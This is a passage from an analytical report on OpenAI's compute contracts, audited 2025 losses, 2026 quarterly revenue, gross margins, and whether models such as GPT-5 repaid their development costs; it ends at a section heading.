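Stargate is the best-known name in the table and the hardest to count. OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Oracle and Middle Eastern investors launched it at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion programme of data centres. In September the partners said they were ahead of schedule and announced five more sites, which according to Fortune (2025) brought the plan to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. Shi writes that ten months later, people familiar with the project told reporters that it was struggling and that OpenAI had returned to plans to build its own sites. OpenAI had also hired Brent Mayo, who helped to build the first Colossus data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI. Part of his job is to make sure OpenAI's cloud partners finish their buildings on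 time, which suggests that the company was worried about delays.

The Georgia data centre is the first that OpenAI is designing and developing itself. The company has secured the land and signed a contract with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, arriving between 2028 and 2032. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a site of that size would cost $160 billion, so the announced $20 billion can cover only a first stage, or the buildings without most of the chips.

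Reported figures for Oracle's contract imply two different annual fees. In mid-2025, *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* cited the Wall Street Journal for a fee of $30 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts. The later figure of $300 billion over about five years implies $60 billion a year, twice as much for the same capacity. The capacity won't all open at the start of 2027, but if it did, OpenAI would owe Oracle $120 billion by the end of 2030 at the lower rate and $240 billion at the higher one, a difference equal to a fifth of the $600 billion target.

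The Nvidia deal changed the most. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Early in 2026 this became a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the purchase on 27 February, along with a new agreement for Nvidia computing capacity. The chip purchases went ahead, and Tech Times reported in June that Nvidia would ship its new Vera Rubin systems to OpenAI in the autumn.

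By August Nvidia had agreed to spend a larger sum, as much as $105 billion, to support a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI is to lease, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The agreement gives OpenAI up to about 8 gigawatts, but only the first 0.8 gigawatts should open by 2028. At the usual $50 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $400 billion. Most of the rent would come due after 2030, too late to count towards any target in the earlier table.

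By December 2026, the figure of about $750 billion was being used for OpenAI's commitments as well as its forecast. The published contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras add up to about $720 billion at face value, which is close to that figure. But some of these contracts run past 2030, so their total does not confirm July's forecast. Moerdler's tally of $614 billion stops at the end of 2030, which makes it the better comparison with the February target. It suggests that OpenAI had by then signed contracts for about as much as it said it would spend.

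### How firmly the contracts bind OpenAI

Under the strictest arrangement, called take-or-pay, the customer reserves capacity and pays for it whether or not it uses it. According to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus, most of its business works this way. Suppliers need these contracts because they borrow to buy the chips, and lenders want guaranteed income. But payment normally begins only when the capacity is ready, so a late data centre delays the customer's bills. The slow progress at Oracle's sites could therefore reduce what OpenAI spends by 2030, even if nobody cancels a contract.

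Staged orders are less binding. OpenAI and AMD agreed on 6 gigawatts, but only the first gigawatt had a start date, and OpenAI can look at its sales before it orders the later stages. A letter of intent or a term sheet is even less binding. It records what two companies intend to agree on, usually without obliging either to sign, and either can withdraw at little cost. Nvidia's investment fell by 70% between the letter of intent and the final agreement. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a start in the second half of 2026, but two months later Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that he expected little from the deal in 2026.

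Many headline figures are also maximums. Nine tenths of the 8 gigawatts in Ohio, for example, have no published opening date. The maximum can be far more than a company is obliged to pay. Parekh reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay Musk's company SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, but that either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. Anthropic is therefore bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any moment. OpenAI has not published its own cancellation terms, which could be as lenient as these or much stricter.

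An announcement is still good evidence that two companies have agreed on a direction and a rough scale. Announced amounts can also turn out too low, as with the Amazon contract, which more than tripled within four months. Announcements leave out the minimum purchase, the payment schedule and the penalty for leaving the contract, which determine how much OpenAI owes. Companies also use announcements for publicity. When OpenAI and AMD announced their deal, OpenAI's president and AMD's chief executive appeared together on television news shows (Goldman, 2025, *Meet the power broker of the AI age*).

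Critics and defenders of OpenAI's spending often disagree about how much of it is firm. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". That would be hard to dispute if all $1.4 trillion were firm, since the company has $13 billion of revenue. Friar gave OpenAI's answer in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware: "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals". The AMD deal and the unscheduled part of the Ohio campus fit this description. The large cloud contracts fit it less well, because OpenAI signed for $610 billion of them before the demand existed.

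If revenue fell short, OpenAI could most easily put off the later orders for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. It could also leave the rest of the Ohio campus unbuilt and slow down in Georgia, although it would probably lose some of what it has paid there. Sachin Katti, who runs compute strategy at OpenAI, described its payment to reserve electricity as considerable, and eWeek reports that the contract includes financial protections to keep Georgia Power's other customers from bearing the cost. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft may be flexible too, but it has no public timetable, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has to spend a minimum each year.

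OpenAI could do much less to reduce its payments for capacity that is already open, such as CoreWeave's and the first part of Amazon's. A supplier might agree to lower or later payments to keep a customer it depends on, but it would want something in return. Ordering fewer chips in 2027 would also do little to ease a cash shortage that year, because the chips it didn't order would mostly have gone into data centres opening in 2028 or later.

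## Accounts: what OpenAI earned and lost in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI signed most of its large cloud contracts in 2025, when its revenue was $13.07 billion. That year it had costs of about $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $38.53 billion. These figures come from financial statements that leaked in June 2026. The journalist Ed Zitron published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. Zitron is an outspoken critic of the AI boom, but an outside auditor had checked the figures, the separate costs add up to the total, and the revenue matches the $13.1 billion in OpenAI's own forecasts.

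### The costs in 2025

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 | Microsoft's part, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn | 3.5 | – |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.50bn | 2.8 | $6.05bn |
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn | 2.5 | $10.59bn |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn | 5.2 | $0.53bn |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn | 1.7 | $0.04bn |
| Total costs | $12.48bn | $33.98bn | 2.7 | $17.2bn |
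| Operating loss | $8.78bn | $20.92bn | 2.4 | – |

Research and development alone cost more than OpenAI's entire revenue in both years. More than half of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft, and Zitron takes that part to be mostly the cost of training models. The other $8.6 billion presumably covers researchers' pay, much of it in shares, and other suppliers. Cost of revenue is the cost of serving customers, mainly inference, and Microsoft received four fifths of it. (These figures imply a gross margin of 43%, well above the "adjusted" 33% in the company's forecasts.)

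Microsoft therefore accounted for just over half of OpenAI's spending. The $600 billion plan averages $120 billion a year, about seven times the 2025 Microsoft bill.

In 2025, OpenAI's costs rose by $21.5 billion and its revenue by $9.4 billion. In dollar terms, this supports TechSpot's statement that the cost of building and running the technology is rising faster than the technology is growing. Revenue grew by a larger percentage than costs, however, and the operating loss fell from 237% of revenue to 160%. Sales and marketing was the only cost line that grew by a larger percentage than revenue. If revenue kept outgrowing costs in percentage terms, OpenAI would eventually make a profit, but at 2025's rates the dollar loss would keep rising for several years first.

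Two of OpenAI's largest shareholders are also its customers. In 2025, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million. If all of this counts as revenue, it was 9% of the year's total. A purchase by an investor is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a company with no stake in OpenAI's success, though there is nothing improper about it.

According to Stan's account of the Financial Times' report, revenue also beat an internal target of $10 billion. But in early 2025 OpenAI was forecasting $13 billion for the year, so the $10 billion target must have been older or deliberately cautious.

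Ordinary growth is enough to explain the gap between OpenAI's booked revenue and its $20 billion run rate for 2025, though Gizmodo suspected "funky business math". Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg report in *OpenAI’s First Half Results* that the company earned about $4.3 billion in the first half of the year, which leaves about $8.8 billion of the year's revenue for the second. By the end of the year, monthly revenue was close to $2 billion.

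### From a $38.5 billion loss to $8 billion of cash

The $8 billion that Reuters reported for 2025 was almost certainly cash burn. The Financial Times later put cash burn at $8.5 billion, according to *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). Getting from the net loss to that number takes four steps.

| Step | Change | Loss after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss attributed to OpenAI | – | $38.53bn |
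| Add the losses attributed to outside investors | +$21.82bn | $60.35bn |
| Remove the change in value of investors' rights | −$41.55bn | $18.80bn |
| Remove interest and other income | +$2.12bn | $20.92bn (operating loss) |
| Remove costs that used no cash, and adjust for timing | about −$12.4bn to −$12.9bn | $8bn to $8.5bn (cash burn) |

The $21.82 billion reflects how losses are divided between owners. A parent company includes all of a subsidiary's losses in its accounts, even if outsiders own part of the subsidiary, and then assigns those outsiders their share. This doesn't reduce the costs, though Zitron describes it as removing them from the loss.

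The $41.55 billion loss is the largest item in the accounts, but OpenAI paid none of it. Before its restructuring in late 2025, many of its investors held convertible interests, or rights that can turn into shares. Some also held warrants, or rights to buy shares at a set price. Accounting rules can treat such rights as a debt. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a right to 1% of a company worth $1 billion. If the company's value rises to $3 billion, the right is worth $30 million, and the company records a $20 million loss because it now owes the investor something more valuable. OpenAI's valuation rose steeply as it raised money in 2025, which produced the loss on paper. The restructuring makes another such loss on this scale unlikely.

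Zitron wrote in his headline that losses grew almost eightfold, comparing the net loss of $38.53 billion with $5.09 billion in 2024. Most of that increase came from the change in the value of investors' rights. The operating loss, which excludes that change, grew about 2.4 times.

The last step involves real costs. They include pay in shares, which came to $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*. At the same rate, it would be about $5 billion for the year. People familiar with the accounts also pointed to computing credits from Microsoft. With such credits, an investor provides part of its investment as a right to use its data centres. OpenAI records a cost when it uses the credits, although no money changes hands.

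Timing explains some of the rest. OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion at the end of 2025 for services it had already counted as a cost, and any increase in that debt over the year reduced the cash it spent. Customers who pay for a year in advance also leave OpenAI with more cash, while buying equipment leaves it with less. Share-based pay and these other items together have to account for $12 billion to $13 billion, which is plausible, but Zitron's figures don't show how much each contributed.

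TechSpot says that removing the accounting adjustment reduces the loss to about $8 billion, and that this better reflects the underlying business. In Zitron's figures, removing only that adjustment leaves a loss of $18.8 billion. The $8 billion figure also excludes employees' shares and computing that Microsoft supplied through credits, both of which are part of the cost of running OpenAI. Once the credits run out, OpenAI will have to pay cash for the same computing.

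The earlier forecasts fit this explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's mid-2025 documents for investors forecast spending of about $22 billion and a loss of $9 billion for the year. The audited costs were $12 billion higher than the forecast spending. That difference is close to the amount in the last step of the table, so the documents had very probably counted cash.

A good part of the net losses attributed to OpenAI for the first nine months of 2025 must have come from the rising value of investors' rights. Those losses, $13.5 billion for the first half and an assumed $12 billion for the third quarter, total $25.5 billion, which is more than the operating loss in the accounts for the entire year. Where's Your Ed At had earlier concluded from the same two figures that operations cost more than $15 billion in three months.

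### The first three quarters of 2026

OpenAI has not published accounts for 2026, so the quarterly figures come from what it told investors and what investors or others told reporters. Unlike the 2025 numbers, these figures have not been described as audited.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Adjusted operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
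| First | about $5.7bn | 5–10% (estimate) | – | – |
| Second | $6.7bn | 18% | $10.1bn | 150% |
| Third | $10.0bn | nearly 50% | $10.9bn | 109% |

The figures for the second and third quarters come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The growth estimate for the first quarter relies on *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, which reported that third-quarter revenue had nearly tripled in a year. That implies revenue of about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and leaves roughly $5.4 billion for the fourth.

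Growth was slow at the start of the year and very fast in the summer. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and for products aimed at companies. Bloomberg also credits aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents. Anthropic's revenue was still higher, at about $17 billion in the same quarter, although the two companies count revenue differently.

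OpenAI's adjusted costs rose from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third, or by about $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue. As in 2025, the loss grew in dollars but shrank as a share of sales.

OpenAI's third-quarter loss has been reported as both $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The smaller figure is an adjusted loss that leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Only the larger figure is comparable with the audited loss for 2025. On that basis, OpenAI lost 135% of its revenue, compared with 160% the year before, and its costs for the quarter were more than two thirds of its costs for all of 2025.

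Cash burn has changed more than the operating loss has. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter and, Forlini reports, expects to burn $45 billion over the full year. That leaves about $41 billion for the other three quarters, or nearly $14 billion each, slightly more than the full operating loss in the third quarter. In 2025, cash burn was only about two fifths of the operating loss, so the gap between the two seems to have closed. OpenAI may have used up much of its credit with Microsoft, and it may be paying for equipment and data centres before they count as costs.

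### Business customers and advertising

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that business customers now provide more than half of revenue and that this part of the company had doubled in the third quarter. If revenue for the quarter was $10 billion and the annual pace had reached $50 billion by the end, a rough calculation suggests that the pace was probably about $30 billion at the start. If business sales doubled to slightly more than half of the $50 billion, they would have added around $13 billion of the $20 billion increase. The rest would have come from consumers, whose spending must also have grown quickly.

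JRJ reports that OpenAI had cut the prices of its latest models to win more of these customers. Lower prices may attract companies that stay and buy more later, or companies that switch to whichever model is cheapest, and one good quarter is not enough to tell which.

OpenAI's advertising business has been growing from almost nothing since February. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, recalls that Altman once called advertisements in ChatGPT a "last resort". Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, compared August's $1 billion run rate with the early years of Google and Facebook, the two largest advertising businesses. He found only a loose resemblance, though he could see why OpenAI hoped to repeat their growth.

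If Friar extrapolated the latest annual run rate of $3 billion from Cyber Monday alone, ChatGPT sold about $8.2 million of advertising that day, compared with $5.5 million on an ordinary day at the earlier rate of $2 billion. The $1 billion increase in the run rate would then reflect $2.7 million in additional sales on a single day.

These run rates imply at most about $1.7 billion of booked advertising revenue in 2026, and probably closer to half that. If the annual pace of sales rose in a straight line from zero in mid-February to the August level, then to $2 billion by the end of November, and was $3 billion throughout December, OpenAI would book about $0.9 billion for the year. That estimate is fairly generous for December, but it is still less than 3% of OpenAI's total revenue. Advertising therefore contributed very little to the good results of 2026, although the 2030 forecast depends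 heavily on it.

### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

In September, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that the figure was approaching $50 billion, citing documents the company had shared with investors. Mills (2026) covered the correction for Axios the same day in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

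Blake attributes the $20 billion gap to method and says sales did not collapse. The third-quarter results support this. An annual pace of $70 billion at the end of September would mean sales of about $5.8 billion that month. Since OpenAI booked $10 billion in the quarter, July and August would have brought in only about $2.1 billion each, less than an average month in the spring. A pace of $50 billion would mean about $4.2 billion in September and $2.9 billion in each of the two months before, which is believable for a fast-growing company.

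The source of the higher number is less clear. Landymore writes that OpenAI itself had given it to investors a month earlier, while an October headline by Dina traced the gap to "OpenAI's own investors". Somebody may have mistaken a target for a result, since OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Or the higher number may count sales through cloud partners in full. Dina notes that OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales, whereas Anthropic includes the partners' share, so someone comparing the two companies could have added that share back. But partners would have to be keeping some $20 billion a year from sales of OpenAI's models, which seems like a lot, so the mistaken target is the simpler explanation.

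### The November stall

At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally. The expected figure must therefore have been about $62.5 billion, nearly on a straight line from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December. To reach the year-end target, OpenAI would have to add in December alone the $20 billion it had planned to add over three months.

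The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and customers who had not increased their spending. A billing error may also have reduced sales. In Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, a republished TechCrunch story, OpenAI product leader Thibault Sottiaux admitted that the company had wrongly discounted the new models for most users. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on one version and 25% faster on the other, so OpenAI had been undercharging by about 29% on the first and 20% on the second.

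The run rate had been flat since the end of September, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.2 until 17 November, and Sottiaux announced the correction eight days after that. A disappointing model and a billing error can therefore explain why sales didn't jump in late November, but not why they were flat in October. The price cuts are a more plausible explanation, because customers who pay less per request have to make more requests for OpenAI to earn the same amount. Stronger competition is another possible explanation. Forlini mentions new models from Google and Amazon, though both came too late to affect October.

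Advertising makes the stall look slightly worse. If the $50 billion includes advertising, and the advertising run rate rose by $1 billion or more in the autumn, the rest of the business must have shrunk a little. But the overall run rate is partly a projection, so a more cautious forecast of usage could lower it even if sales were still rising.

OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into a more diversified business and was in "the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology". It pointed to advertising, its cybersecurity products and the doubling of its business run rate in the third quarter. OpenAI didn't dispute the November figure in its reply, and the run rate doubled before the stall began. Advertising is still too small to make up for flat sales elsewhere.

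### The 2026 forecast against results

The quarterly figures are enough for a rough check on what OpenAI told investors in February.

| | Revenue |
|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7bn |
| Second quarter | $6.7bn |
| Third quarter | $10.0bn |
| Fourth quarter, at a pace of $50bn a year | $12.5bn |
| 2026 (estimate) | $34.9bn |

The total is about 16% above February's forecast of $30 billion, just below July's $36 billion and almost equal to the $35 billion OpenAI now expects. It is an estimate, because the fourth quarter isn't over and a run rate can overstate sales. But OpenAI needs only $7.6 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $30 billion, so it will almost certainly beat the February forecast. The stall has only a small effect on this year's sales. If the run rate had risen steadily to $70 billion, fourth-quarter sales would have been about $15 billion, which is $2.5 billion more than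 estimated here.

The stall may also not be visible in the fourth-quarter result. Revenue of $12.5 billion would be 25% higher than in the third quarter even if monthly sales hadn't grown since September, because the third-quarter total includes the weaker months of July and August. The lack of growth would show only in the first quarter of 2027.

Earning $35 billion instead of the forecast $30 billion makes the 2030 target easier to reach. OpenAI needs to grow 68% a year to get to $280 billion, rather than 75%. The result also shows that customers will pay for these products on a very large scale.

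It is a much weaker guide to the four years after that, because growth varied so much within 2026. If OpenAI kept growing at its third-quarter rate, its annualized revenue would reach $280 billion by the end of 2027. At its first-quarter rate, it would not get there until well into the 2030s. In June, an investor who assumed that growth would stay at 18% a quarter would have predicted revenue of just under $30 billion for the year, narrowly missing the company's forecast. By November, OpenAI could easily meet that forecast, but sales had stopped growing. If sales stayed at the November level throughout 2027, OpenAI would earn $50 billion that year, well short of even the $62 billion it forecast in February.

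## Cost estimates: gross margin and the price of running the models

How much OpenAI's sales contribute to its compute plan depends on the cost of serving customers. The Information reported that the company's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, although OpenAI had forecast 46%. It blamed cloud server costs, which rose faster than revenue. Anthropic also missed its gross margin forecast. Successful software companies usually have gross margins above 70%.

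Inference, or running the models, was the main cause. The Decoder reports that its cost quadrupled in 2025, partly because unexpected demand forced OpenAI to buy more expensive capacity. Sacra puts the cost for that year at $8.4 billion.

The unexpected demand brought OpenAI little extra revenue. At a 46% margin, the company would have spent about $7.1 billion to earn its $13.1 billion. At 33%, it spent about $8.8 billion, or $1.7 billion more, while revenue beat the company's forecast by only $100 million. Much of the extra use therefore probably came from people who paid nothing or a flat monthly fee. The higher price of the capacity also accounts for some of the added cost.

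Sora 2, OpenAI's app for making short videos, is one example of use that brought in little revenue. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that people made about 330 million videos with it in 2025, which cost OpenAI roughly $250 million. That would be about 15% of the $1.7 billion. OpenAI shut Sora down early in 2026.

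### Why the 2025 margin was 70%, 43% or 33%

OpenAI's compute margin, which counts only the cost of running models for paying users, rose while its adjusted gross margin fell. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) gives a compute margin of 70% for October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and about 35% in January 2024. The audited accounts imply a third figure, 43%.

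Two items can explain nearly all of the differences. The first is inference for free ChatGPT users. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, which leaves $3.9 billion of Sacra's total for everyone else. The second is the share of revenue that OpenAI gives Microsoft under their deal. Neither company has confirmed the rate, but reports put it at about 20%, or $2.6 billion for the year.

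| Step | Change | Amount left | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | – | $13.07bn | 100% |
| Subtract inference for paying users | −$4.5bn | $8.57bn | 66% (compute margin, full year) |
| Subtract other direct costs | −$0.39bn | $8.18bn | 63% |
| Subtract Microsoft's revenue share | −$2.61bn | $5.57bn | 43% (audited accounts) |
| Add the revenue share back | +$2.61bn | $8.18bn | 63% |
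| Subtract inference for free users | −$3.9bn | $4.28bn | 33% (adjusted gross margin) |
| Subtract the revenue share again | −$2.61bn | $1.67bn | 13% (after all these costs) |

This is a reconstruction, because OpenAI hasn't published its definitions. It assumes that the accounts include Microsoft's share in cost of revenue and free users' inference in sales and marketing. The $0.39 billion of other direct costs is what remains of the audited $7.50 billion cost of revenue after subtracting the other two items. The calculation didn't have to produce an adjusted margin of 33%, so the match is some evidence that the assumptions are right. A full-year compute margin of 66% is also reasonable, since the margin began the year at 52% and had reached 70% by October.

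The same assumptions would explain why sales and marketing costs grew fivefold in 2025. Without $3.9 billion of inference, those costs come to $1.8 billion. Sevilla and colleagues also think that OpenAI's marketing figure for the first half of the year included free users' inference. If the reported figures for cost of revenue and total inference are both correct, OpenAI must have booked at least $0.9 billion of inference outside cost of revenue, because cost of revenue was the smaller of the two.

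Zitron found that Microsoft charged OpenAI only $527 million under sales and marketing. Other suppliers would have had to provide at least $3.4 billion of the $3.9 billion of computing for free users, which fits poorly with Microsoft providing about three quarters of the computing for paying users. OpenAI may have moved free users to newer suppliers, or it may divide the costs in some other way.

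The drop from 40% to 33% is doubtful. If inference quadrupled to $8.4 billion, it cost about $2.1 billion in 2024. But a compute margin averaging around 45% that year would mean that inference for paying users alone cost $2.0 billion. That leaves almost nothing for the many people who used ChatGPT for free, so the 2024 figure may exclude most of their costs. In the audited accounts, the gross margin rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, although moving free users' costs into marketing would raise the margin in both years.

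The adjusted margin is the most useful of these measures for assessing the compute plan, because OpenAI has to pay for free users' inference no matter where it books the cost. The compute margin is better for judging whether paid products are worth selling, and by that measure OpenAI did well in 2025.

### Later figures

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and cost of revenue of $3.5 billion, a gross margin of 39%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* says this was up from 33%, while Zhang (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, says it was down from 42%.

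Both can be right, because they compare the new quarter with different periods. Long, writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the 33% was the margin in the first quarter of 2025, so its match with the adjusted margin for that full year is a coincidence. Zhang compares the new quarter with 2025 as a whole (43% with ordinary rounding). If revenue in early 2025 was a third of $5.7 billion, the margin for the rest of that year must have averaged about 44%. The new quarter's margin was therefore higher than a year earlier but lower than the average for the preceding nine months.

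Advertising might account for part of the decline. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February, and once free users bring in revenue, the cost of serving them becomes a direct cost of that revenue. If OpenAI moved some of that cost out of marketing, its gross margin would fall even if its total spending stayed the same. OpenAI hasn't explained the decline.

No gross margin is available for the second or third quarter, and the operating losses for those quarters can't substitute for it because they include research spending. In the first quarter, OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development, almost four times its gross profit of $2.2 billion.

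### What moves the margin

AI companies measure use in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the cost per token. The gross margin depends on how the cost of the task compares with its price.

Suppose a task uses 10,000 tokens, which cost OpenAI $2 per million to process, and the customer pays 4 cents. The task costs OpenAI 2 cents, so its gross margin is 50%. If better chips and software halve the cost per token, the margin rises to 75%. If a new version of the model then reasons at length before answering and uses three times as many tokens, the cost rises to 3 cents and the margin falls to 25%. If a competitor then forces OpenAI to cut its price by 20%, to 3.2 cents, the margin falls to 6%. OpenAI now earns less per task than it did at the start, even though its chips, software and model have all improved.

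That example has a fixed price per task, which is roughly how a subscription works, although OpenAI can limit how much subscribers use. Companies that buy through the API pay by the token, so a longer task costs them more. OpenAI keeps its margin but risks losing the customer.

There is good evidence from 2026 that inference can get cheaper, but it covers only a small part of ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*, Palazzolo reports that engineers told colleagues in June they had more than halved the cost of running existing models. They first applied the method to visitors without an account, and the number of Nvidia chips needed to serve them fell to a few hundred. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* points out that nobody has said how many chips it took before. Guests can use very few features, so the method may save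 less on the full product.

Halving the cost of serving all its free users in 2025 would have raised OpenAI's adjusted margin from 33% to 48%. Guests are only some of those users and are probably cheap to serve. Nvidia's better chips, the Vera Rubin systems, were not due until the autumn, too late to affect the margins published so far.

The evidence on tokens per task is less direct. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents call a model repeatedly, often rereading the same files each time. OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens this takes, but customers notice the bills. According to Zhao, also at Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said at a staff meeting in July that heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, got high bills and started looking for alternatives. OpenAI sells a similar tool, Codex, and TechSpot reports that some business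 customers were resisting prices based on tokens.

Zhang reports that in late July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and of the related model Luna by 80%. Businesses had become more careful about spending on AI and were moving work to cheap Chinese systems, according to CBINEWS (2026), a Chinese trade site summarizing the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The cuts also won customers. JRJ cites third-party data suggesting that some companies came to OpenAI for something cheaper than Claude.

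A 20% price cut on a product with a 43% margin reduces the margin to 29% if costs stay the same. After an 80% cut to Luna's price, OpenAI would lose money on every sale unless its margin on Luna had been above 80% or the cost of running it had fallen steeply. Customers would also have to buy five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. OpenAI's costs for Luna were probably already low, but it may also have accepted a loss to gain customers.

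The cost of each token also depends on how much of its computing capacity OpenAI uses. Long reports that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had commitments to buy an estimated $665 billion of computing from cloud providers by 2030, and Zhang describes them as irrevocable. OpenAI forecast exactly the same total in February for running and training its models, so either it had signed contracts for all the computing it planned to use or someone has mistaken a forecast for a commitment. To the extent that OpenAI must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, a fall in demand would raise the cost of each token it sold.

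### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have both suggested that individual AI models make money even though their companies do not. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion the following year, after running costs. If the company spends $5 billion on the next model that same year, it loses $3 billion, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to develop.

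Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Nobody outside the company knows what a single model earns, so they analyzed all of OpenAI's products during those four months together. They published their results in January 2026 and revised them in March, raising the estimate for inference and lowering the one for marketing.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
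|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1bn | Growth from $1bn a month in July to about $1.7bn in December |
| Inference and related computing | $4.3bn | The 33% margin for 2025, spread over the year in line with revenue |
| Staff | $1.2bn | 40% of pay for about 3,500 employees, mostly in shares |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn | Reported 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2bn | Reported 2024 spending, scaled up |

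After paying for inference, OpenAI had about $1.8 billion left, a gross margin of 30%. After its other costs, excluding research, it roughly broke even. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Sevilla and colleagues repeated the calculation many times, drawing each input from a plausible range. In 90% of these runs, the gross margin was between 25% and 45%, and the operating margin before research was between −30% and 10%, with a middle estimate of −5%. They left out Microsoft's revenue share because they consider it a division of profits between two companies, not a cost of running AI. If it were included, OpenAI would have lost about $1.3 billion before research.

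The 30% figure isn't independent evidence for the leaked 33% margin, because the calculation starts from that margin. The calculation also assumes that inference cost the same share of revenue all year. The compute margin rose during 2025, so OpenAI may have kept more than 30% in the later months.

The audited accounts, which leaked after the study, suggest that its marketing estimate was too low. If free users' inference accounted for $3.9 billion of the $5.73 billion that OpenAI spent on sales and marketing in 2025, other sales and marketing spending during GPT-5's four months was about $0.85 billion, instead of the study's $0.5 billion. That would lower the operating margin by almost six percentage points but leave it well within the study's range. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

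### Why GPT-5 did not repay its development

Developing a model is a one-off cost, and the model's earnings depend on how long customers keep using it. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out. At roughly $450 million of gross profit a month, OpenAI would have needed 11 months to earn that back. GPT-5 was its main model for only four months, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

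OpenAI's audited accounts make this result look worse. They show that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, while the study's figure was about $15 billion. If the same 35% of that spending fell in the four months before the launch, the cost was about $6.7 billion and the payback time was nearly 15 months.

The comparison's main weakness is that nobody can say exactly what GPT-5 cost to develop. Counting the earlier reasoning models that contributed to it would raise the figure, while assigning some of the work to the successors it helped would lower it. The end date is also debatable, because customers who came for GPT-5 didn't leave when OpenAI replaced it. Sevilla and colleagues therefore tried adding GPT-5.2, the next main model. Gross profit rose to around $4 billion by early March, but development costs rose to over $7 billion, so the two models together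 still hadn't paid for themselves.

This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that each model had already covered its own cost, at least for OpenAI in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later models, because a model could repay its development cost within a few months if monthly gross profit grows much faster than development costs. But OpenAI forecasts that training will cost more than its total revenue in both 2026 and 2027, so gross profit could not cover training in either year, however high the margin.

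### What $280 billion would leave in 2030

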